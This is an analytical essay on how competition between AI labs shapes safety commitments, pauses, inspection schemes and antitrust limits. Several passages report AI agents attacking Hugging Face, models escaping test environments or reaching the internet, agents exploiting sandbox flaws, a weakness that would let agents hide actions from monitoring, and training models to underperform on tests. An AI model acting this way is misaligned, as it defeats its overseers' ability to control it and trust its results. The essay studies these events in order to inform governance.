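Under its framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophes if it couldn't reduce the risk. If a competitor's model already made the same catastrophe possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it.

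### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy was stricter. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to pause. But since 2024, a footnote had let Anthropic consider lowering its requirements if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. The pledge was therefore not quite unconditional, although many people thought it was.

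On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says the overall danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

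Some of the necessary safeguards may also be very hard for one company to achieve alone. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security that would protect the weights even from well-funded state hackers. It treats this as a goal for the whole industry and won't promise to meet it if others don't.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting this openly, since quietly breaking the old promise later would have been worse. But he thinks the company has basically given up hard commitments and will now release models whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable.

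The timing supports the critics. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, the company dropped the rule that might soon have forced it to stop.

Anthropic's argument also assumes that its rivals would behave the same whatever it did. If the race is a stag hunt, each company needs evidence that the others will hold back before it does so itself, and a pledge to pause whatever the others do can provide that evidence. Conditional promises can leave everyone waiting for someone else to go first. But Anthropic could always rewrite its policy with its board's approval, so rivals had good reason not to rely on the old pledge. I think it's reasonable to abandon a pause that would achieve nothing, but Anthropic's argument doesn't show that its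 pause would have been futile.

### What Anthropic promises now

An appendix to the current policy sets out three promises that depend on competitors:

- *If Anthropic is in the lead*: it has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
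- *If its competitors are careful*: it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case. It will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
- *If a competitor has a better safeguard*: Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. This happens if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress and seems likely to increase it further.

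Anthropic may already have reached this point. METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In a separate review, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the models at that time posed low catastrophic risks.

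On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier, Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met it. The two statements are compatible, but they make it hard to tell whether Anthropic is "about to develop" a highly capable model in the sense relevant to the appendix.

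The promise to delay also requires a clear lead. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic's policy doesn't define what "soon" means. Anthropic makes that judgement itself and warns that it will often lack the information to be sure. Outsiders have even less information. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a post by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said the company had redacted what was driving its acceleration from METR's report, partly to avoid giving others "a roadmap" for going faster.

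| Policy | Trigger | Who decides | What the company must publish | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A careful rival is close to building AGI first | Not specified | Nothing | OpenAI stops competing and helps |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | A rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | The change, and support for the claim that its safeguards remain stronger | OpenAI may lower its safeguards |
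| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | A clear lead, or careful rivals | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy; sometimes also the board and trust | Regular risk reports, with a comparison of rivals if this helps justify a risky decision | Anthropic delays if necessary |
| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025 | Others don't adopt similar protections | Internal councils | No notice of the change | Google may not adopt them either |
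| Meta's framework, February 2025 | Another model already makes the catastrophe possible | Senior managers | No notice of the change | The rule to stop development may not apply |

### A careless rival

Suppose a developer called Borealis releases a model that can guide someone with a basic science degree through making a known biological weapon. Its filters stop only 20% of dangerous requests. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a new model with the same ability, but their filters stop 99%.

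OpenAI would first have to confirm what Borealis's model can do. It could then argue that strict filters on ChatGPT prevent fewer attacks now, because anyone ChatGPT refuses can use Borealis instead. If OpenAI relaxed its filters so that they stopped only 90% of dangerous requests, ten times as many would get through, but its safeguards would still be far stronger than Borealis's. OpenAI would have to judge whether this "meaningfully" raised the overall risk. If it decided that it didn't, it could make the change and announce it. Borealis might fix its filters a month later, but the clause sets no deadline for OpenAI to restore its own.

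Anthropic's policy is stricter in this case. The company promises to maintain or improve its current protections against this kind of weapon whatever its rivals do, so it could not weaken its filters. It could still cite Borealis to defend releasing a model it considered risky. If that comparison played a major part in the decision, Anthropic would need approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If it also judged the industry-wide risk to be high, it would have to publish how its models and safeguards compared with its rivals'.

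The result is different if Borealis's model can automate AI research. Anthropic then no longer has a clear lead, and not all its competitors are careful, so one careless company is enough to release it from both of its promises to delay. Anthropic could still choose to pause, as it made clear in a later version of the policy, but it would not be obliged to. The commitments are therefore weakest in a close race with a reckless competitor, which is also when, judging by the race models, caution is hardest to maintain.

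### Launches that changed a rival's plans

The most direct evidence that a rival's launch can change release dates is a post by Altman. In January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model to great acclaim, he wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", though he didn't say that it would shorten any tests.

The evidence on testing comes more from unnamed sources. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Testers had about six months for GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, which could be true even if the gains did not make up for all the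 lost time. METR said on the record that it had tested o3, one of the models concerned, in a relatively short time.

A similar dispute followed the launch of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests into about a week, and The Wall Street Journal reported that managers had wanted to launch before Google's event. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners on safety.

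Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and about two weeks later Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff that the press obtained. He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Verge's unnamed sources said it had planned to release the model later that month, and The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had wanted more time to improve it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the model had been in development for months and that the code red wasn't why it came out that week. This is good evidence that Gemini 3 changed OpenAI's priorities, but weaker evidence that it brought the release forward. There is no public evidence that OpenAI cut its safety tests.

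Google has faced claims similar to those about OpenAI. In 2023 Bloomberg reported, citing internal documents and interviews with current and former employees, that Google had overruled staff who thought its chatbot Bard wasn't ready. Google was hurrying to compete with ChatGPT at the time.

When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". He also accused OpenAI of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on these allegations. Proving them would not necessarily show that OpenAI rushed because of its competitors, since a company can also rush to please investors or reach its own goals.

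### Delays despite competition

Developers have also held models back even when the delay helped their rivals. Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but kept testing it, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became famous, while Anthropic didn't release Claude until the following March.

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years so that it could run more safety tests. Altman pointed out that the company couldn't take the weights back once it released them. Moonshot released a strong open-weight model the same day, but OpenAI still waited more than three weeks to release its own.

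Something close to the Borealis example also happened that month. xAI launched Grok 4 without publishing a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it. OpenAI didn't relax its own safeguards in response. About a week later, it launched ChatGPT agent with its strongest biological safeguards up to then, treating it as having High biological capability. Anthropic had introduced similar protections for Claude Opus 4 in May. OpenAI must announce any use of its competitor clause, and it doesn't appear to have announced one since then.

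The clearest recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in late September because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests. OpenAI gave up this launch when Anthropic and Google were about to release new models. But it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and the gap was short. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also had unusually strong legal and political reasons to avoid another incident.

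Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). How much this will affect the company is not yet known. A pause in releases doesn't necessarily slow development, since unreleased models were behind much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, according to The Indian Express.

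### How safety frameworks spread

In what looks like a race to the top, Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI (2023) introduced its framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

But there are other explanations. METR had been promoting the idea to several companies, and the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Before that summit, OpenAI had announced that it was working on a framework. Most of the later frameworks came out around the deadline companies had accepted in Seoul. The law is now a factor too. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026).

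Weaker terms can spread in the same way. Google DeepMind made some protections depend on what other developers do in February 2025, OpenAI added its clause in April, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Nobody has shown that one copied another, and all three may have been responding to the same problem. Matching a rival's promise can also be easier than matching its practice, as OpenAI's more limited access for embedded evaluators shows.

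### Ranking the companies

Rankings could encourage a race to the top by making safety easier for customers and employees to see. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI, publishes the best-known one. For the December 2025 edition, the institute gathered evidence on 35 indicators from public sources and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Eight independent experts then graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for preventing human extinction.

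| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |

Three Chinese developers also got a D or D−. No company, including the top-ranked one, got better than a D for its plans to prevent extinction.

The three companies with the best grades also have the most capable models. This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that the companies that cut the most corners win. But rich companies can afford larger safety teams and more detailed reports, and the experts relied mostly on what companies disclosed. The grades are also a year old, so they don't reflect Anthropic's new policy or the break-ins of 2026.

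Rankings also depend heavily on method. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how companies manage risk, put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in July 2025, while the Future of Life Institute's experts put Google far ahead. The institute isn't a neutral observer. Techkoll reports that in November 2026 the institute published a statement condemning Anthropic, the company its experts had graded highest, for pursuing AI that can improve itself.

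### Why the effect of competition is hard to isolate

To measure how competition affects safety, researchers would need to know how the same company would have behaved without rivals. No such comparison exists, and other things have changed at the same time. Automated tests are faster than manual ones, new laws require some disclosures, and the break-ins made every developer more cautious about at least some of its work.

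The known cases are also a biased sample. Employees are more likely to speak to journalists when they think a launch was rushed than when the tests went smoothly. Companies have good reason to publicise a delay that makes them look responsible. They may also say a model needed more safety work when the real problem was that it wasn't good enough.

In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released four major models in ten days. At that pace, almost every launch comes soon after a competitor's, whether the company rushed it or chose the date months earlier. This makes it hard for researchers to compare releases that followed a rival's launch with releases that didn't.

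## Proposals to slow development together

Leading figures at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had publicly supported slowing AI development before the companies' run of launches in November 2026. They usually explain carrying on by saying that a company that slows down alone falls behind. During 2026, employees, executives and outside researchers proposed ways around this problem, and OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training.

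### Four kinds of slowdown

People use the word "pause" for several arrangements that need quite different things in order to last.

| Arrangement | How it works | What it needs in order to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | One developer stops some of its work, whatever its rivals do | Enough money and support from staff and investors to risk falling behind |
| Conditional offer | One developer promises to stop if its rivals do | Rivals who believe the offer, and a way to show that they have met the condition |
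| Joint pause | Several developers stop the same work, each for as long as the others do | Precise terms, a way to detect cheating, and permission under competition law |
| Government-backed limit | A law or regulator restricts every developer within its reach | Legal authority, inspectors and penalties |

A developer that offers to slow down only if its rivals do gives up nothing until they accept. In June 2026 Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. Antitrust law might prevent one, as Felstead (2026) discusses in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the software engineer's newsletter Tech Trenches, dismissed the idea of slowing down only if every rival did as "a pledge that never has to be kept". Such an offer can still be useful in a stag hunt, where each party does best by cooperating if the others do too, but rivals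 can't tell from the offer itself whether it is sincere.

The US government has already restricted the release of some AI models. Export controls took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks in 2026, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns, according to Fortune (2026). These restrictions limited who could use the models but did not limit how fast the companies could train their successors.

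### The employees' letter

Employees of leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The 1,134 signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of AI development.

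More than 1,200 people eventually signed. The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Someone who thinks a slowdown would be a mistake today could still sign it to have the option later. This probably helped attract signatures, so the total doesn't show how many people want to slow down now. An earlier open letter for a moratorium on superintelligence drew over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety, but few of the signatories could have carried out a moratorium.

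John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, went further in a comment beside his signature, saying he wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. A day after the letter came out, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

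### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei had thought that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, he wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was just as badly behaved but more capable could take over much of the internet.

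Amodei wasn't proposing to stop training. He wanted models to improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. His plan had three steps:

- *Embedded evaluators*: every frontier developer takes them in, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
- *Coordination among democracies*: developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Some of this would need government help to be legal.
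- *Global coordination*: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

The later steps depend on the evaluators, since a promise to slow down is of little use if nobody can check it. This dependence matters more than the order of the steps. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, not to any particular speed.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that all four of the biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India points out in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman agreed only on the need for pacing, apart from his promise on evaluators, and Musk wrote only "Dario is right."

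### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

The training pauses of 2026 were all unilateral. Neither company appears to have made its pause depend on the other's.

| Pause | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; the large run stayed on hold until 28 August | Not fully public |
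| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | Security tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on security |

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI announced the August pause after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, and that the company moved resources into safety. Anthropic wrote at the end of that month that it had suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

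The September pause began after one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to reach the internet. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut the environments off from the internet.

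OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had reported further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), so OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to continue.

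Anthropic's delay affects *pretraining*, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Dozens of engineers moved from improving models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller experiments continued and will make up for some of the lost time.

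Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. The newsletter accepts that the delay is probably real, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. METR's team inside Anthropic could in principle check the dates too. A better criticism is that the delay hasn't yet had much effect that customers would notice, since Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made news, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

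These pauses show that a leading lab can stop important work for a week or two, and probably for six weeks, without an agreement. They provide little evidence about whether it would stop for six months while a rival carried on.

### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei announced the delay in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejected a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He proposed a US law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let regulators block models that are too dangerous.

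The law would also slow the use of AI to build better AI. After training a new frontier model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. Anthropic now waits 14 days, with an exemption for safety work, as La Nación reports in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

The effect of a waiting period depends on how often a developer trains a new model. If it trains one every ten weeks, a 14-day wait takes up a fifth of that time, and a 90-day wait is longer than the whole interval. If it trains one a year, a 90-day wait takes up about a quarter of the interval. The rule would slow development most when progress is fastest, and people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development would lose little by accepting it.

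On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different approach, in which labs would share limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI system may become and would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. The developers agree much more on the need for limits than on what to limit. One company wants to limit the speed of a process, another wants to limit the level of a capability that nobody yet knows how to measure well, and Hassabis has endorsed a principle.

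### Opponents and sceptics

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," as Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large labs could afford the fixed cost of compliance but that companies making many small custom models could not. Limiting the costly duties to the most dangerous models would weaken this objection, as it would for an industry standards body, but safety campaigners worry about small models that anyone can download and alter.

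Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, citing Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He apparently thinks each company can be careful on its own. In June 2025, well before these proposals, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and that developing it safely means developing it in the open. Nvidia would also sell fewer chips if its customers trained less.

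Other critics would welcome limits but doubt that companies will impose them on themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei was worried enough to write an essay but not to delay Anthropic's share listing. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, because the government can punish a bank that ignores its supervisors. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that OpenAI did delay its own listing, saying it would continue its safety work first.

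In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to state whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant developer and country joined it. If Amodei would not, competition isn't his real reason for continuing to develop AI.

Some changes in conduct have followed the statements, including the new evaluators and Anthropic's delay. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws to slow development. According to reporting that Ya Libnan summarises, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and some want to stop training new ones.

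### A pause between two developers

A small calculation shows why a joint pause depends on detection. Suppose developers A and B agree to pause for six months, each on condition that the other does. The payoffs are invented and the same as in the earlier example of two cooperating companies, but they now apply to each month:

- If both pause, each gets 4.
- If both race, each gets 2.
- If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

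If cheating stays hidden, the victim keeps pausing for all six months. If detection is reliable and takes a month, the victim starts racing too after that month, and each side gets 2 a month from then on. The table gives A's total.

| | B keeps the pause | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **No detection:** A keeps the pause | 24 | 0 |
| **No detection:** A cheats | 30 | 12 |
| **Detection after a month:** A keeps the pause | 24 | 10 |
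| **Detection after a month:** A cheats | 15 | 12 |

Without detection, A does better by cheating whatever B does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Detection turns the game into a stag hunt, because A then loses 9 by cheating on an honest partner but still does better by cheating if B cheats. A should therefore keep its word if it thinks B is more than about 18% likely to do the same.

Inspections can deter cheating even if they sometimes miss it. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching a cheat after a month and otherwise never caught it, cheating on an honest partner would be worth 22.5 on average, less than the 24 from keeping to the agreement. But detection has to be fairly quick, because a developer gains by cheating if it stays hidden for more than four of the six months.

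The calculation assumes that B can catch up after A cheats. If A's head start were so valuable that A still earned 4 a month after B found out, cheating would bring A 25 and the pause would fail. That could happen if AI were rapidly improving itself, the situation that worries Amodei. False alarms are also a danger, because B might start racing over a breach that never happened.

### What inspectors could check

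The developers or a regulator must decide what to limit before anyone can detect a breach. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, compared many possible limits about a week after the employees' letter. The table draws on that comparison, with some simple additions.

| What the rule limits | What inspectors could observe | How a developer might evade it |
|---|---|---|
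| Computing power for research | The share of chips that serve customers | Have another company generate training data, or train on customers' conversations |
| Large training runs | The start date and size of each run | Divide one run into several smaller ones, or prepare data for a rapid restart |
| AI's role in AI research | Which models do research, and when the developer finished training them | Describe work on capabilities as safety research |
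| Capabilities | Test results for internal models | Train a model to do badly on the tests |
| Public release | The launch itself | Keep using the model inside the company |

A limit on releases is the easiest to check, because anyone can see a launch, but it would not cover internal prototypes.

Checking computing power takes more work. In one of the group's proposals, developers would use at least 70% of their chips to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. For a lab with 100,000 chips, this could work as follows:

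1. The lab declares where its chips are and what each group of them does.
2. Inspectors compare the declaration with purchase records, cloud contracts and electricity use.
3. They examine samples of the lab's internal records to confirm that the 70,000 chips assigned to customers really are serving customers.
4. Employees can report a false declaration without losing their jobs.
5. A regulator penalises the lab if it has broken the rule.

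Inspectors would need precise measurements because capability research uses only a small share of the lab's chips. If the lab secretly moved 5,000 chips from serving customers to capability research, it would double the chips used for that research, while the share serving customers would fall only from 70% to 65%. Inspectors who could measure that share only to the nearest ten percentage points might miss the change.

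Safety research is even harder to police, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The group proposes making labs publish the results and most of the code. A lab that used these chips to improve its product would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. However, labs might keep their best methods out of published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant. The group therefore suggests starting with about 5% of computing power and raising the share if the rule works.

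Another of its proposals is stricter than Amodei's waiting period. It would bar AI systems from assisting with AI research until perhaps nine months after their training ended. Inspectors would have to review a model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research.

The group's preferred long-term system would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe and might allow about 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk, their combined chance of causing a catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group admits this is an enormous risk by the standards of aviation, but thinks racing would be worse. Compared with a limit based on counting chips, a limit based on judgement is also easier for companies to lobby against and for a hostile government to abuse.

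A government agency could do this work and force a company to open its records, though creating one with that power might take an act of Congress. Of the independent evaluators already inside the labs, only METR's team at Anthropic has close to the access that the checks on computing power would require. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded evaluators would be enough inside the United States if the government backed them with penalties.

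### A developer that stays out

Suppose a third developer, C, refuses to join A and B and takes some of their customers while they pause. For simplicity, C doesn't change what A gets by racing.

| Developer C | A's monthly loss to C while pausing | A's total if it keeps the pause | A's total if it cheats and B notices after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the pause | 0 | 24 | 15 |
| Stays out, far behind | 1 | 18 | 15 |
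| Stays out, close behind | 2 | 12 | 15 |

If an outsider, C, is close behind developers A and B, their pause breaks down even though they can monitor each other perfectly, because pausing brings them no more than racing would have. One weak outsider doesn't break the pause, but a long pause gives it time to become strong.

A and B could agree to resume development if C came within a certain distance of them, but C hasn't agreed to let anyone inspect its internal models. A US law would solve this if C were an American company such as xAI or Meta, but it would not bind a Chinese lab.

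### Would China overtake?

In Trump's objection, China is developer C. Amodei shares part of this concern, and Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* shows that technology companies have also used the Chinese threat to lobby for looser regulation and military contracts. This lobbying is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but the argument could still be right.

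How long American labs could slow down without losing their lead depends largely on its size. The AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight months. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If Chinese labs kept going at full speed, a single six-week delay at every American lab would use up between a sixth and a third of a four-to-eight-month lead. The United States could delay once and stay ahead, but it would lose its lead if it did so every few months.

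If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs might too, because they learn from American research and, through distillation, from American models. For that reason, the AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese labs would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, questions whether China would overtake the United States at all. No one can test these estimates without an actual slowdown. If a year is about right, the United States could gain one year of Amodei's "extra year or two" by itself, but probably not two without losing its lead. Amodei supports tighter controls on chip exports partly to lengthen the time available.

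The argument for racing also assumes that American labs can keep their models from being stolen. The AI Futures Project thinks the labs' security is far from good enough to stop a determined foreign government. If Chinese spies could steal a model's weights soon after training, a faster American lab would also speed up China. A slowdown that labs used to improve their security, as Anthropic says it is doing, might lengthen the American lead.

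It isn't clear that China would refuse to take part. The state-run newspaper Global Times described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. That reaction is not surprising, since his plan invites China to cooperate while tightening limits on its access to chips. But the American and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is much less than an inspection system but could help them begin one.

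Inspecting another country would be harder than inspecting a company. A government can hide a data centre or tamper with monitoring equipment, and it may not protect employees who report a breach. The Toda Peace Institute recommends giving the United Nations a role and learning from arms control, in which rivals have checked each other's compliance despite very little trust.

Until such a system exists, the United States could slow down by itself and speed up again if Chinese labs came too close. This would work only if the United States noticed in time. Public tests measure the models a Chinese lab has released, but the lab could be using a better one internally.

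## What competition law allows

Even if developers could verify a joint pause, they would still need to know whether they could lawfully agree to one. Competition law (*antitrust* in the US) restricts agreements between rivals, and a good motive is often no defence. Warning another lab about a jailbreak carries little legal risk, but agreeing with that lab to stop training carries a large one.

### What Section 1 forbids

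Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Since 1911 the Supreme Court has read this as banning only unreasonable restraints, because a literal reading would ban many ordinary business contracts.

A plaintiff has to prove an agreement. It doesn't have to be written down, and an exchange of assurances over dinner can be enough. But companies are allowed to watch their rivals and respond. If Google delays Gemini because it sees Anthropic delaying Claude, the two have not agreed to anything. In a 2007 case about telephone companies, the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit alleging only similar behaviour should be dismissed at the outset.

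Courts then usually apply one of two tests:

- *Per se rule*: the court condemns the agreement without considering its benefits. This applies to rivals that fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, because such agreements are almost always harmful.
- *Rule of reason*: the plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can then argue that they could have achieved this in a less restrictive way.

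Companies win most cases under the rule of reason, so the choice of test often decides the outcome.

Exchanging information can break the law even if the companies never discuss what to do with it, because the exchange is itself an agreement. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against cardboard box makers who told one another their latest prices on request, a practice that had kept prices stable. For AI developers, launch dates may be just as sensitive. A lab that fears a rival will launch in March has a reason to hurry and to keep its prices low. If the rival tells the lab it won't launch before June, the lab has less reason to do either, and its customers may wait longer or pay more.

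In the Oxford race model, knowing each other's capabilities can often lead teams to race harder. Safety researchers can therefore object to developers sharing this information because it may intensify competition, while antitrust lawyers can object because it may reduce competition.

The Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes. The FTC, state attorneys general and customers can bring civil cases, and customers who win can collect three times their losses. If a six-month pause cost each of 20 million subscribers $1 a month, their losses would be $120 million and the award would be $360 million. A court could make any one of the companies pay all of it.

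### Four kinds of cooperation

The table lists four arrangements from the lowest legal risk to the highest.

| Arrangement | Harm a court would look for | Design features that reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a vulnerability | Warnings that also reveal launch dates or product plans | Share only the flaw and the repair; keep a record; let each company decide how to respond |
| Cross-testing released models | Testers who learn a rival's plans, or companies that agree to hold back products | API access only; testers who don't work on products; no say over a rival's launch |
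| A common safety standard | Rules that shut out smaller developers or stop members from doing better | Open membership; an outside board; a minimum that anyone may exceed |
| A joint pause | Later products, less choice and slower innovation | A government order if possible; otherwise an independent auditor, narrow triggers and a short time limit |

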